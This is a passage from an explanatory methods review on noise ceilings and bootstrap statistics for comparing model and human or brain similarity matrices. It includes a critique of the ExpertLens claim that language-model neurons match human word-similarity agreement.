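A standard error always refers to some imagined repetition of the study, often one that tests new people on the same items. The default tests in Nili and colleagues' toolbox worked this way when there were at least 12 people. They compared scores across people and treated the items as fixed, so the result holds only for those items. If a study uses 60 nouns and claims that a model's concepts match human concepts, readers will expect the match to hold for a different 60 nouns, and the standard error has to account for the variation between sets of nouns.

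Schütt and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models that did equally well across 1,000 items, testing them on smaller random selections of those items. On any given selection, one model would do slightly better by chance. Tests that allowed only for differences between people should have mistaken this for a real difference at most 5 per cent of the time, but with 40 simulated people they did so 60 per cent of the time. Adding people raised the error rate because it made the measurement of the chance difference more precise. Tests that also allowed for the choice of items kept the error rate below 5 per cent.

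Tan and Deng's results show the same thing in real data. The image model DINOv2 scored significantly higher than CLIP, another image model, when they tested the difference across people (*p* = 0.008), but not across scenes (*p* = 0.13). The choice of scenes alone gave DINOv2's score a 95 per cent interval of 0.064 to 0.134. All 17 sets of features were well short of the ceiling, and this held across both people and scenes.

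The uncertainty from the choice of people is easy to calculate. A model's score is an average over people, so its variance is the variance of the individual scores divided by the number of people. The uncertainty from the choice of concepts is harder to calculate, because no concept has a score of its own to average. With 100 concepts, each one appears in 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so one unusual concept affects 99 entries of the matrix.

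The *bootstrap* uses the data as a stand-in for the wider population. The method draws 100 concepts at random from the 100 in the study, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then rebuilds the matrices, leaves out pairs that match a concept with itself because every model would get those right, and computes the score again. After many rounds, the spread of the scores estimates how much the result depends on the choice of concepts. A *two-factor bootstrap* resamples both people and concepts in every round.

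Done in the obvious way, this overstates the uncertainty. Let *P* be the variance due to the choice of people, *C* the variance due to the choice of concepts, and *E* the variance due to noise in the individual judgments. Repeating the whole study would give a variance of *P* + *C* + *E*. Approximately, the different versions of the bootstrap give:

- people only: *P* + *E*
- concepts only: *C* + *E*
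- both at once: *P* + *C* + 3*E*

The noise comes along with the people whenever the computer redraws them, and with the concepts whenever it redraws those. Redrawing both counts it once for each and once more for the combination. Schütt and colleagues cancel the surplus by doubling the sum of the two single-factor results and subtracting the third:

2 × (*P* + *E* + *C* + *E*) − (*P* + *C* + 3*E*) = *P* + *C* + *E*.

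For example, if *P* is 2, *C* is 5 and *E* is 1, the three bootstraps give 3, 6 and 10, and the corrected variance is 2 × (3 + 6) − 10 = 8. They checked the correction on simulated brain scans, for which they knew the right answer, and on recordings from mice. In the simulations, it was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 items.

Schütt and colleagues call the uncorrected version conservative, which is true when the aim is to show that two models differ, because an inflated standard error makes it less likely that a test will find a difference that isn't there. But when the claim is that a model has reached the ceiling, the inflated standard error makes a real gap easier to miss. Ignoring the fact that the concepts are a sample makes the confidence interval too narrow, so an equivalence test could conclude that the gap is small for concepts in general when it is small only for the ones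 in the study.

Some studies test every item in the population of interest. Schütt and colleagues give the example of an experiment on finger movements that used all five fingers. Most studies of concepts test only some of the items in a wider population, and the bootstrap assumes that these are a random sample from it. Resampling 60 animal names does not show how a model represents "debt" or "promise".

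### What the Python toolbox tests

These methods are available in rsatoolbox, a free Python package. As of 2025, its standard method is a *t*-test with bootstrap standard errors. Users choose whether the results should generalise to new people, new concepts or both. Tests of generalisation to new people alone are still by far the most common in published work.

The package tests each model against zero, against the other models and against the lower bound of the noise ceiling. Beating zero is easy. Schütt and colleagues point out that even very different representations tend to correlate positively, because physically very similar things are close together in nearly all of them.

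The comparison with the lower bound is one-sided and tests only whether a model is significantly below it. If it is, the chart shows a small grey drop hanging from the band above the model's bar. A model has no mark if it reaches the ceiling or if the study was too small to show that it falls short. The package does not run an equivalence test by default, so anyone who wants to claim a match has to compute the confidence interval for the gap and judge whether it is narrow enough.

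Testing several models at once makes it even harder to show that any one of them falls below the ceiling. Researchers usually control the added risk of false positives with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With nine models, each needs a *p*-value below about 0.0056 to count as below the ceiling. A model that falls short by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.02, has a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.006, so it would be significantly below the ceiling if tested alone but would appear to have reached it if tested with eight others.

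## Simulations and reanalyses that test the estimates

Nobody knows the true noise ceiling of real data, so researchers can't check an estimate directly. They can instead test the estimation methods on simulated data, where they set the signal and noise themselves, and reanalyze published results. Most of the ceilings found to be wrong were too low, which made the models look better than they were. Nearly all of this work concerns brain recordings, and only some of its results apply to comparisons of similarity matrices.

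### A signal that differs from person to person

Maier and colleagues conducted the main test of the methods. They study *encoding models*, not representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each point in a person's brain recording, an encoding model learns the weighted sum of a network's activations that best predicts the response. Researchers fit the weights on one part of the recording and score the predictions on the rest. They usually fit separate weights for each person, whereas RSA compares everyone with the same model matrix.

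Maier and colleagues describe the recording at one point in the brain, on one trial, as

*v* = *b* + *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *η*.

Each *φ* is a latent signal, a pattern of responses across the stimuli. One might be high for animals and low for tools. The weights *w* give the strength of each latent signal at that point, *b* is a constant and *η* is noise. A trial can be a repeated viewing by the same person or a single viewing by a different person.

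Classical test theory assumes the weights are the same on every trial. This is roughly true when one person sees the same pictures again under the same conditions, but not across people, because their brains differ in anatomy and organisation. Even within one person the weights may change, since electrodes sit in slightly different places from session to session and a picture is no longer new the second time.

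The paper compares five estimators. The first two in this table estimate the ceiling for an average of many trials, and the others estimate it for a single trial.

| Estimator | What it computes | If the weights stay the same | If the weights differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half with Spearman-Brown | Correlation between averages of two halves of the trials, corrected for length | About right | Too low |
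| Across-trial variance | Variance of the average response, minus the noise estimated from the spread between trials | About right | Too low |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlation of each trial with the average of the others | Approaches the ceiling from below | Stays too low |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Correlation of each trial with the average of all trials | Usually approaches the ceiling from above | Becomes too low as trials are added |
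| Leave-one-out prediction | A regression that predicts one trial from all the others, extrapolated to an endless supply of trials | Tends to come out too low | Tends to come out too low |

### Why the estimates come out too low

To see what goes wrong, suppose there are two uncorrelated latent signals, each with a variance of 1. At a given point in the brain, half of people express only the first signal and the other half only the second. Everyone's noise also has a variance of 1.

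An encoding model that contains both signals can give each person the right weights and predict that person's signal exactly, so the true ceiling is √(1/2), or 0.71. But the average over many people is an equal mixture of the two signals, which correlates at 0.71 with either of them. The leave-one-out correlation therefore levels off at 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50 as more people are added. The trial-to-mean correlation settles at the same value.

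With a ceiling of 0.50, a model that scores 0.50 explains only half of the explainable variance, although it seems perfect. A perfect model scores 0.71, or 141 per cent of the supposed ceiling, so a correctly computed score can exceed the ceiling.

For averaged responses, the error shrinks as the number of people grows. With four people, two of each kind, the average signal has a variance of 0.50 and the average noise a variance of 0.25, so the true ceiling is √(0.50/0.75), or 0.82. The across-trial variance method counts the differences between people as noise and subtracts 0.17 from the signal variance, so it estimates the ceiling as √(0.33/0.75), or 0.67.

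| People | True ceiling for their average | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

These "true" ceilings depend on what counts as signal. Maier and colleagues count everything reproducible in a person's responses, because an encoding model can learn it. They acknowledge that someone who asks whether a model captures what brains have in common should count only the latent signals that most people share. That would lower the true ceiling, but the estimates would still be too low because people mix the shared signals in different proportions.

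### Simulated and real recordings

To test these predictions, Maier and colleagues simulated recordings from a grid of 100 points. Each latent signal was strongest at one spot on the grid and faded with distance. In half of their settings the spots stayed in place, and in the other half they moved by up to five grid steps in each direction on every trial. They chose the remaining settings so that the simulated results would resemble those from three real datasets:

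- brain scans of one person who saw 100 pictures 12 times each
- electrical recordings (EEG) from one person who saw 200 pictures 80 times each
- brain scans of 16 people who watched the same 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock*

When the spots stayed in place, the first four estimators behaved as the theory predicts. When the spots moved, both methods for averaged responses underestimated the ceiling. The trial-to-mean correlation, which researchers often use as an upper bound, fell below the true ceiling with about eight or more trials.

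Leave-one-out prediction did better than leave-one-out correlation but levelled off far below the true ceiling. Each new person adds more predictors to the regression, which then generalises less well when the recording is short. The curve that researchers use for the extrapolation also flattens too early. Maier and colleagues suggest that this may be why encoding models so often score above ceilings estimated this way.

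The simulations also showed an error in the other direction. The average estimate was too high when there were few trials and the true ceiling was low. If the signal is weak, chance can make the estimated signal variance negative. The usual methods replace negative estimates with zero but leave estimates that are too high by chance unchanged, which raises the average.

In the real recordings, the estimates changed with the number of trials much as they did in the simulations. This similarity supports the theory but does not identify the true ceilings, because many combinations of settings produce the same curves but different ceilings. If the weights differ between trials, the ceiling for averaged responses could lie anywhere between the estimate and 1.

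Maier and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an interval when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available. Suppose a model scores 0.40 and the ceiling is at least 0.50. The model has reached 40 per cent of the ceiling if the ceiling is 1, and 80 per cent if it is 0.50, so the result is reported as "between 40 and 80 per cent". For a model that scores 0.55, the interval would run from 55 to 100 per cent, and there would be no score of 110 per cent to explain.

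### What carries over to similarity matrices

Leave-one-out estimates are too low for encoding models because these models make a different prediction for each person. An RSA model makes one prediction for everyone. In the example with two signals, the best single prediction is the equal mixture, which scores 0.50 against each person, the same as the leave-one-out correlation. RSA therefore avoids the bias unless researchers fit a separate version of the model to each person.

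The bias for averaged responses also matters less for a model not fitted to the participants. An encoding model can learn the particular mixture of signals in the four people it was fitted to. A fixed set of distances between word embeddings stays the same whichever four people a researcher recruits, so for this model their individual quirks are noise, and the split-half estimate correctly counts them as noise.

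The error from weak signals comes from how the estimate is calculated, so it should affect similarity judgments as well. It is most likely in small studies. Ten concepts make 45 pairs, but each concept appears in nine of them, so the similarity matrix contains less independent information than 45 separate measurements would.

Researchers can also estimate a ceiling from repeated measurements of the same people. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) notes that this ceiling is typically higher than the similarity between different people's brains. If people rate the same words twice, their agreement with themselves reflects their personal views as well as shared ones, so it is too strict a standard for a model of what people share.

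### The 2014 claim about visual cortex

A well-known result in this field had to be corrected because of its noise ceiling. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 model representations with scans of the human inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They used 96 pictures and Kendall's τ_A, and estimated the ceiling at between 0.26 and 0.48.

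The best layer of a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled images scored 0.24, just below the band. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then built a combined model. Using a separate set of pictures, they trained three classifiers on the network's features to recognise animate things, faces and bodies. They fitted 11 weights to the brain data, one for each of the network's eight layers and one for each classifier. To avoid testing the model on pictures it had been fitted to, they estimated the weights from 88 pictures at a time and predicted distances for the other eight. The combined model scored 0.38, well inside the band, and they concluded that it fully explained the part of the data that was not noise.

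Six years later, Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity*, reported that the 2014 study should not have included this ceiling. The study had averaged the human data across participants before comparing them with the models, to make them comparable with the monkey data, but the ceiling reflected the variation between individual participants. This mismatch made the ceiling too low, as in the earlier example with 20 raters.

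With a suitable ceiling, the best model no longer reached the lower bound, but it was not significantly below it, so the result is ambiguous. Storrs and colleagues say the claim that the model "fully explains" the data is overstated.

They add that the paper's other claims are unaffected. This is clearly true of the models that fell short of the ceiling, since a higher ceiling only widens the gap. It is less obvious for early visual cortex, where the 2014 paper reported that several models reached the ceiling.

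### Ceilings for fitted models

Storrs and colleagues also had to work out a suitable ceiling for a model with fitted weights. If researchers fit the weights to some people's data and then test the model on the same people, it can benefit from their quirks, even on new pictures. The ordinary lower bound leaves each person out, so it lacks this benefit and the comparison favours the model. But weights estimated from limited data are never quite right, which puts the model at a disadvantage.

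The solution is to calculate the score and the ceiling on the same held-out data. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, did this with scans of 24 people who saw 62 pictures:

1. Set aside five people and 12 pictures for testing.
2. Average the other people's matrices for the other pictures, and fit the model's weights to this average.
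3. Use the weights to predict the distances among the 12 test pictures, and correlate the prediction with each test person's matrix.
4. For the lower bound, correlate each test person's matrix for those 12 pictures with the average matrix of the people who were not set aside. For the upper bound, use the average of everyone.
5. Repeat with 200 different divisions of people and pictures, and average the results.

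In each division, the model and the lower bound predict the same people's responses to the same pictures, and neither has used those people's data. The procedure is then repeated on 1,000 bootstrap samples to measure the uncertainty.

Before fitting, every layer of all nine networks in the study was significantly below the lower bound. After the researchers reweighted the features within each layer, five networks had at least one layer that was not significantly below it. The researchers did not correct for multiple tests, for the reason given at the end of the last section.

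Reweighting also changes what a match means. Storrs and colleagues concluded that training a network to recognise objects produces useful features but does not readily give them the same relative prominence as in the human brain. If a language model's concepts match human ones only after reweighting, the model contains the information needed to build human-like distances between concepts, but its own distances are different.

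Fitting a model's features to brain data doesn't always improve its score. Tan and Deng reduced each of their image models' features to 40 components, then reweighted them to match EEG data for some of the Berlin street scenes. On the held-out scenes, reweighting lowered the scores of 15 of the 16 sets of image features. Tan and Deng attribute this to overfitting, which a test on the training scenes could easily have missed.

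Choosing a model's best layer is also a mild form of fitting. Tan and Deng picked the layer that best matched the average data of all 61 people. They then repeated the choice using 60 people, testing it on the one left out each time, and always got the same layer for all 12 models with several layers. They didn't test the choice on new scenes, so the chosen layer might still suit these 55 scenes better than others.

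### Scores above the ceiling

When a model beats its ceiling, the ceiling is probably too low or the model had access to some of the noise in the test data. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* (Walters, King and colleagues, 2022) reports many such cases. Five cognitive scientists labelled 44 task conditions with 36 features, such as visual word recognition and motor planning. For each of 23 people, a model learned how these features relate to brain activity from 42 conditions, then predicted the activity maps for the other two. The ceiling for each person and condition was the square root of the correlation between maps from different scanning sessions.

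On average, the predictions correlated with the real maps at 0.71, and the ceiling was 0.80. But the model scored above the ceiling in 176 of the 1,012 combinations of person and condition (17 per cent).

Walters and colleagues give two reasons. First, the five people with the least reliable data were 22 per cent of the group but accounted for 42 per cent of these cases, so their reliability estimates may have been too low. Second, fifteen of the conditions, about a third, came in sets of three related versions of a task, such as easy, medium and hard mental rotation. These conditions accounted for 70 per cent of the cases. The model had often learned from one or two versions of a task before it predicted the third, which probably raised its scores.

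The second reason can't be the whole explanation. Related training data can make a model better, but even a perfect model should not beat a correct ceiling except by chance. If models beat it regularly, either the related conditions share noise, perhaps because people did them in the same scanning session, or the ceiling is too low.

The study also shows why a ceiling should be reported with a baseline. Walters and colleagues shuffled the labels so that each task had another task's features. The predictions still correlated with the real maps at 0.54, two thirds of the average ceiling, because the model mostly predicted the average map and a person's maps for different tasks have much in common.

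### One result as 51 per cent or 21 per cent

Even when the ceiling is correct, it can be unclear what a percentage refers to. The best model that Tan and Deng tested reached 51 per cent of the lower bound but explained only about a fifth of the explainable (reliable) variance. The table shows how they calculated the second figure.

| Measure | Best model |
|---|---|
| Average correlation with one person's matrix | 0.098 |
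| The same, as a share of the lower bound (0.193) | 51% |
| Correlation with the average matrix of all 61 people | 0.390 |
| The same, corrected for noise in the average | 0.456 |
| Share of the reliable variance explained | 21% |

The last two rows use the correction for attenuation. The averages from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.578, which gives a reliability of 0.732 for the average over all participants. Dividing 0.390 by √0.732 gives 0.456, and squaring that gives 0.21.

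The two measures ranked the 17 sets of features almost identically (the rank correlation was 0.985), so the choice between them hardly affects which model looks best, though it greatly affects how good the models seem, especially when the match is weak. For example, people's ratings of the scenes, which Tan and Deng also compared with the EEG data, reached 14 per cent of the lower bound but explained only 1.3 per cent of the reliable variance.

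### Noise on the model's side

Copies of a network trained from different random starting values may differ. The ceiling can account for this if it is set to the square root of the product of human and model reliability, as an earlier section described. In *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, Chen and Bonner (2024) tested this formula on simulated models and brains whose true similarity they had set. Scores followed the ceiling closely when only noise lowered them, but stayed below it, even for the most reliable features, when the models and brains really differed.

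Chen and Bonner then compared brain scans with copies of a real network that started training from different random values. The copies and the brains agreed well on the few dimensions where their responses varied most. Agreement fell quickly on the weaker dimensions, although many of these were reliable in both. An overall similarity score depends mostly on the strongest dimensions, so it can hide this disagreement.

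Whether the ceiling should include model noise depends on the claim. If the claim is about a training method, differences between networks trained with it are noise, and ignoring them makes the ceiling too high. If the claim is about one network, its embeddings are fixed and their reliability is 1, so lowering the ceiling would make that network look better than it is.

The same arithmetic applies when measurements of a single language model vary by chance. A researcher might estimate a concept direction from a random sample of prompts, or ask the model for similarity ratings and get a different answer each time. Suppose the human ratings have a reliability of 0.75 and the model's distances, measured with one set of prompts, have a reliability of 0.60. The highest expected correlation is √(0.75 × 0.60), or 0.67, compared with 0.87 if the distances were perfectly reliable. Averaging the distances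 over four sets of prompts raises their reliability to 0.86 by the Spearman-Brown formula, which raises the ceiling to 0.80.

Running more prompts costs less than hiring more human raters, so it is better to average over more prompts than to accept a lower ceiling. The prompts should also differ in wording, because a bias caused by one prompt's wording would recur each time that prompt was used and be counted as signal.

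### Errors, their direction and their remedies

Underestimating the ceiling makes the model look better than it is, and overestimating it makes the model look worse. The first two rows of the table come from earlier sections.

| Error | Direction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Treating reliability as the highest possible correlation | Ceiling too low | Take the square root |
| Reporting only the upper bound, which includes each person in the average | Ceiling too high | Report the lower bound as well |
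| Scoring a model on averaged data against a ceiling for individuals | Ceiling too low | Use the same target for both |
| Fitting a model to each person but estimating the ceiling from other people | Ceiling too low | Treat the estimate as a lower bound and report an interval |
| Fitting and testing a reweighted model on the same people | Score too high for the ceiling | Compute both on the same held-out people and items |
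| Letting the training data share noise with the test data | Score too high | Keep related conditions and sessions together when dividing the data |
| Replacing negative estimates of weak signals with zero | Ceiling too high | Collect more items and trials |
| Reading a share of the ceiling as a share of variance | Model looks better than it is | Divide the squared correlation by the reliability |
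| Ignoring differences between training runs or samples of prompts | Ceiling too high | Average over more of them, or include model reliability in the ceiling |
| Including differences between training runs in a claim about one fixed network | Ceiling too low | Use human reliability alone |

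## A claim examined: expert neurons and human word similarity

ExpertLens compares concepts in a language model by finding the neurons that respond to each concept and measuring how much two concepts' neurons overlap. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the results agree with human judgments about words as well as people agree with each other. In an early version of their paper, the best of three models correlated with the human data at 0.79, and the human figure was 0.84. But the 0.84 measures how well two particular people agreed with a crowd. The noise ceiling for the same data is nearer 0.93, so a model that scores 0.79 explains about 72 per cent of the explainable variance.

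Fedzechkina and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025 as *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2026. Both abstracts describe a match with "inter-human alignment levels", and the final one adds that ExpertLens matches people more closely than sparse autoencoder features do. All the ExpertLens figures below come from early versions.

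### Finding the expert neurons

The method comes from research on activation steering, in which researchers look for neurons they can adjust to make a model write about a chosen concept. To find the neurons for "dog", they need sentences about dogs and sentences about other things. For ExpertLens, other language models wrote the sentences: GPT-4, a small open model from Mistral, and an unreleased chat model. One prompt asked for ten sentences with as many facts as possible about the concept, and another asked for ten one-sentence stories. Both prompts included a dictionary definition of the word, so that the sentences for "poppy" would all be about the flower.

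The researchers then run the sentences through the model they are studying and record how active each neuron is. A neuron that responds to dogs should be most active on the dog sentences. To measure this, they rank the sentences by the neuron's activation and calculate its *average precision*. At each dog sentence in the ranking, they work out what share of the sentences so far are about dogs, and then they average these shares. Here are two imaginary neurons, tested on three dog sentences and three others:

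| Neuron | Sentences, from highest activation to lowest | Share at each dog sentence | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog, dog, other, dog, other, other | 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 | 0.92 |
| B | other, dog, other, other, dog, dog | 1/2, 2/5, 3/6 | 0.47 |

A neuron is an *expert* on a concept if its average precision is above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, neuron A is an expert on dogs and neuron B is not.

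A neuron unrelated to dogs will have an average precision close to the proportion of dog sentences if it is tested on a long list of sentences, so a threshold of 0.5 is strict when one sentence in ten is about dogs but useless when half are. In networks with random weights, the most common number of experts for a concept was zero, which suggests that few neurons passed the threshold by luck.

### From shared neurons to a correlation

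ExpertLens represents each concept by its set of experts. The similarity of two concepts is the *Jaccard similarity* of their sets, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose "dog" has 100 experts, "cat" has 80, and they share 60. The two sets contain 120 different neurons, so the similarity is 60/120, or 0.50. If "car" has 90 experts and shares 10 with "dog", the similarity is 10/180, or about 0.06.

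The similarity measure depends on how many experts each word has. If "animal" had only 20 experts and all of them were among the 100 experts on "dog", the similarity would be just 20/100. In the largest model, broad words such as "animal" overlapped less with members of their category than close members, such as "dog" and "cat", did with each other. The paper suggests this is because narrower words occur together more often in text, but unequal set sizes could have the same effect.

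Fedzechkina's team applied the method to three models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models have 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team computed the similarity of the two words in each of 1,000 pairs from the test portion of the MEN dataset, then calculated the Spearman correlation between these similarities and the human scores. The correlations were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79, respectively. When the team used the models' embeddings of single words instead, the correlation was 0.25.

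Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.79 falls slightly short of 0.84. With 1,000 independent pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for 0.79 would run from about 0.77 to 0.81. The true interval is somewhat wider because the same words can appear in several pairs, but the result still looks more like a small shortfall than a tie.

### Where the 0.84 comes from

Bruni, Tran and Baroni built the MEN dataset by showing online workers two pairs of words at a time and asking which pair was more closely related. Workers compared each of the 3,000 pairs with 50 randomly chosen pairs, and different workers could judge different comparisons. A pair's score reflects how often workers chose it, on a 50-point scale. The designers preferred comparisons to the ratings used in the older WordSim-353 test because people use rating scales differently.

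No two workers judged the same set of comparisons, so nobody can calculate how well MEN's raters agree with each other. To get some idea of human agreement, Bruni and Baroni, two of the dataset's three creators, each rated all 3,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings correlated at 0.68. The average of their ratings correlated with the MEN scores at 0.84, which Bruni and colleagues suggested could serve as an upper bound on what computational models can realistically achieve.

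This is the human figure in the ExpertLens comparison. The two raters were specialists who had designed the dataset, so they were not a typical pair of people. The figure also isn't a noise ceiling, because the raters' average contains errors that a perfect model would not make.

Other models have exceeded it. The Association for Computational Linguistics' table of published results, *MEN Test Collection (State of the art)*, lists three methods from 2017, 2019 and 2020 that score 0.866 or 0.867 on the 1,000 test pairs. All three are hybrids, meaning they combine statistics from large collections of text with other sources of knowledge about words. The 2017 method, for example, uses ConceptNet, a database of facts about how things are related.

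### Recomputing the ceiling

The two correlations that Bruni and colleagues published are enough for a rough estimate of the ceiling, using the formulas for reliability from earlier. The two authors correlated at 0.68, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the reliability of their average is

2 × 0.68 / (1 + 0.68) = 0.81.

Suppose that the authors and the crowd were judging exactly the same thing, so that only noise kept their scores apart. The correlation between them is then the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

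0.84 = √(0.81 × *R*),

where *R* is the reliability of the MEN scores. The ceiling is √*R*, which is 0.84/√0.81, or about 0.93.

The table compares each score with the old and new limits. The last column shows the squared correlation divided by *R* (about 0.87).

| Method or people | Correlation with MEN | Share of 0.84 | Share of the recomputed ceiling | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
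| Single-word embeddings | 0.25 | 30% | 27% | 7% |
| ExpertLens, lowest-scoring model | 0.70 | 83% | 75% | 56% |
| ExpertLens, middle model | 0.77 | 92% | 82% | 68% |
| ExpertLens, best model | 0.79 | 94% | 85% | 72% |
| Average of two of MEN's authors | 0.84 | 100% | 90% | 81% |
| Best hybrid | 0.867 | 103% | 93% | 86% |

The claim about human agreement holds in one sense. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.68 and their average correlates with MEN at 0.84, then each person's ratings alone must correlate with MEN at about 0.77 on average. (Averaging cancels some of their errors, which raises the correlation by a factor of 2/√(2 + 2 × 0.68), or 1.09.) So the best Pythia model correlates with MEN slightly better than one of MEN's authors typically would, and slightly worse than the two authors' average. It seems reasonable to say that ExpertLens does about as well as one careful person.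 But as with the 20 imaginary raters earlier, a model can do as well as one more person and still leave a good deal unexplained.

Comparing the model with the 0.68 would be misleading in the other direction, because that figure was computed against one person's ratings rather than the crowd's scores.

### How far to trust the 0.93

The estimate depends on four assumptions, and the most doubtful is that the authors and the crowd judged the same thing. The authors, two computational linguists, may share ideas that most people don't have about which words go together. If so, part of the gap between them and the crowd is a real difference of opinion rather than noise, and the crowd's scores are more reliable than the calculation implies. If the authors' noise-free ratings correlated at only 0.95 with the crowd's, the ceiling would be 0.98.

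The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that the two authors were equally consistent. If one of them had made all the errors, the same two correlations would imply a ceiling of 0.92. That is the lowest value unequal consistency can produce, so it hardly matters which author was the better rater.

The other two assumptions are technical. First, the published figures are Spearman correlations, for which the formulas are only approximate. Second, the authors rated all 3,000 pairs, while the model scores are for the 1,000 test pairs. The difference in pairs should matter little, because in the results listed by ACL, a method's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 0.01.

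The design of MEN provides a separate check on how high the ceiling could be. If all the workers ranked the 3,000 pairs identically and never made a mistake, a pair that ranked above 70 per cent of the others would win about 35 of its 50 comparisons, but it might win 32 or 38, depending on which opponents it met. Across all the pairs, the true winning shares would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The random choice of opponents would add an average variance of 1/300. The reliability would then be 25/26, or 0.96, and the ceiling would be 0.98. Real workers are less consistent, so the ceiling should be lower.

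The ceiling is therefore probably somewhere between 0.92 and 0.98. The best ExpertLens model explains 74 per cent of the explainable variance if the ceiling is 0.92 and 65 per cent if it is 0.98. Giving the same comparisons to two separate groups of workers and correlating their scores would produce a firmer estimate of the ceiling.

### An old habit in word-similarity research

Word-similarity researchers have long used individuals' agreement with an average rating as a limit for machines. In 1995 Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, proposed measuring how similar two words are from their positions in a hierarchy of concepts. He tested this method on a short list of word pairs that people had rated in an earlier psychology experiment. He also asked ten new people to rate the pairs, and their individual ratings correlated with the earlier group's mean at just under 0.9 on average. Resnik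 called this an upper bound for a computer doing the same task, but a perfect model could have scored higher, as with MEN's 0.84.

SimLex-999, which Felix Hill, Roi Reichart and Anna Korhonen published in 2015, has two measures of human agreement. Its raters correlated with each other at 0.67 on average, and with the mean of the other raters at 0.78. Researchers score models against the mean ratings, so only the 0.78 is comparable to a model's score. The noise ceiling is higher than both figures. About 50 people rated each pair, and if any two of them correlate at 0.67, the mean has a reliability of about 0.99. A perfect model would score above 0.99 against it, while a model at 0.67 would explain less than half of the explainable variance.

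MEN's 0.84 belongs to the same tradition, and the MEN paper offered it only as a rough guide. It becomes a problem when a later paper uses it as the standard for matching human judgments.

### The baselines

Some of the improvement from 0.25 with embeddings to 0.79 with expert neurons could come from the input text rather than from looking at individual neurons. The embeddings come from single words, which give the language model no context, and the activations it produces help predict what comes next. The expert neurons come from many sentences about each concept, written by other language models working from a definition.

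A fairer test would use embeddings of sentences, which also have context. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that ExpertLens significantly outperforms these too, so the choice of neurons probably contributes something. The cleanest test would average the embeddings of the same sentences for each concept and measure how much of the gap remained.

Older word vectors are a much stronger baseline than the single-word embeddings. GloVe, from 2014, gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on how often words occur near each other. It scores 0.798 on MEN's test pairs, according to ACL's table, which is level with the best ExpertLens result. GloVe doesn't process sentences and has no layers, so this much agreement with people is weak evidence that a model has anything like a human concept of a dog.

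ExpertLens can still be useful, because an interpretability method is meant to describe a particular model, and GloVe can't reveal what is inside Pythia. The comparison shows only that a score of 0.79 on MEN is possible without much understanding of the words.

The final version's comparison with sparse autoencoders also needs care. If an autoencoder gives each feature a single meaning, "dog" and "cat" may share few features, even though the model treats the two animals as alike. A measure based on shared features would then match human judgments poorly, even if each feature was easy to interpret. Most expert neurons, by contrast, respond to several related concepts, so an expert on "cat" is often an expert on "dog" as well. ExpertLens depends on this overlap.

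### The choice of threshold

A threshold of 0.5 matched human judgments best. The researchers also examined much stricter thresholds, up to 0.9, at which only highly specialised neurons qualify. Choosing the threshold that best matches the human data is a mild form of fitting, like choosing a network's best layer. MEN includes 2,000 development pairs, so researchers can make such choices without using the 1,000 test pairs.

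Fitting the threshold can't explain much of the result, though, because picking the best of a handful would be unlikely to add more than 0.01 or 0.02 to the correlation. The standard error of a correlation of 0.79 across 1,000 pairs is about 0.012, and the scores at neighbouring thresholds rise and fall together because they share most of their neurons.

The threshold matters more for interpreting the result. The human-like pattern was clearest when ExpertLens included neurons that were only moderately good at recognising a concept. This fits the idea that similarity between concepts is spread over many neurons with partly shared roles. It fits less well with the idea, suggested by the word "expert", that a few neurons each stand for one concept. The paper also notes that ExpertLens scores each neuron separately, so it could miss information that only a combination of neurons carries.

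### Related words and similar words

Fedzechkina's team describe their human data as similarity judgments, but Bruni and colleagues asked MEN's workers only how "related" words were. Their instructions gave as examples "car" and "automobile", which mean nearly the same thing, and "wheels" and "car", which are different things that belong together, so a high MEN score can reflect either kind of relation.

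SimLex-999 was designed to separate similarity from association. Its raters, instructed to judge similarity alone, gave "coast" and "shore" 9.00 out of 10 but "clothes" and "closet" only 1.96. In WordSim-353, where the instructions did not make this distinction, the same pairs scored 9.10 and 8.00. A model that rates things found in the same place as if they were alike would do well on WordSim-353 and MEN but badly on SimLex-999.

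ExpertLens may well have this weakness. Sentences about closets tend to mention clothes, so a neuron that responds to clothing could become an expert on both. The overlap would then reflect how often the two topics occur together. That is sensible for a language model to learn, and it is what people rated in MEN, but it gives no evidence that the model represents closets and clothes as different kinds of thing. Running ExpertLens on SimLex-999 would test this.

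### Evidence from other sentences and from training

Several of the paper's controls support the more modest claim that expert neurons pick up something real. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the representations were stable across datasets and across models. The experts are therefore unlikely to depend on the particular sentences, for instance by responding to phrases GPT-4 often uses rather than to the concept. Stability also means that the model's side of the comparison contains little noise, so there is no strong reason to lower the ceiling to account for it.

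A harder worry is that the sentences themselves contain the human-like pattern. GPT-4 will mention fur, pets and vets whether it writes about dogs or cats, so counting the words that two sets of sentences share might predict MEN scores fairly well.

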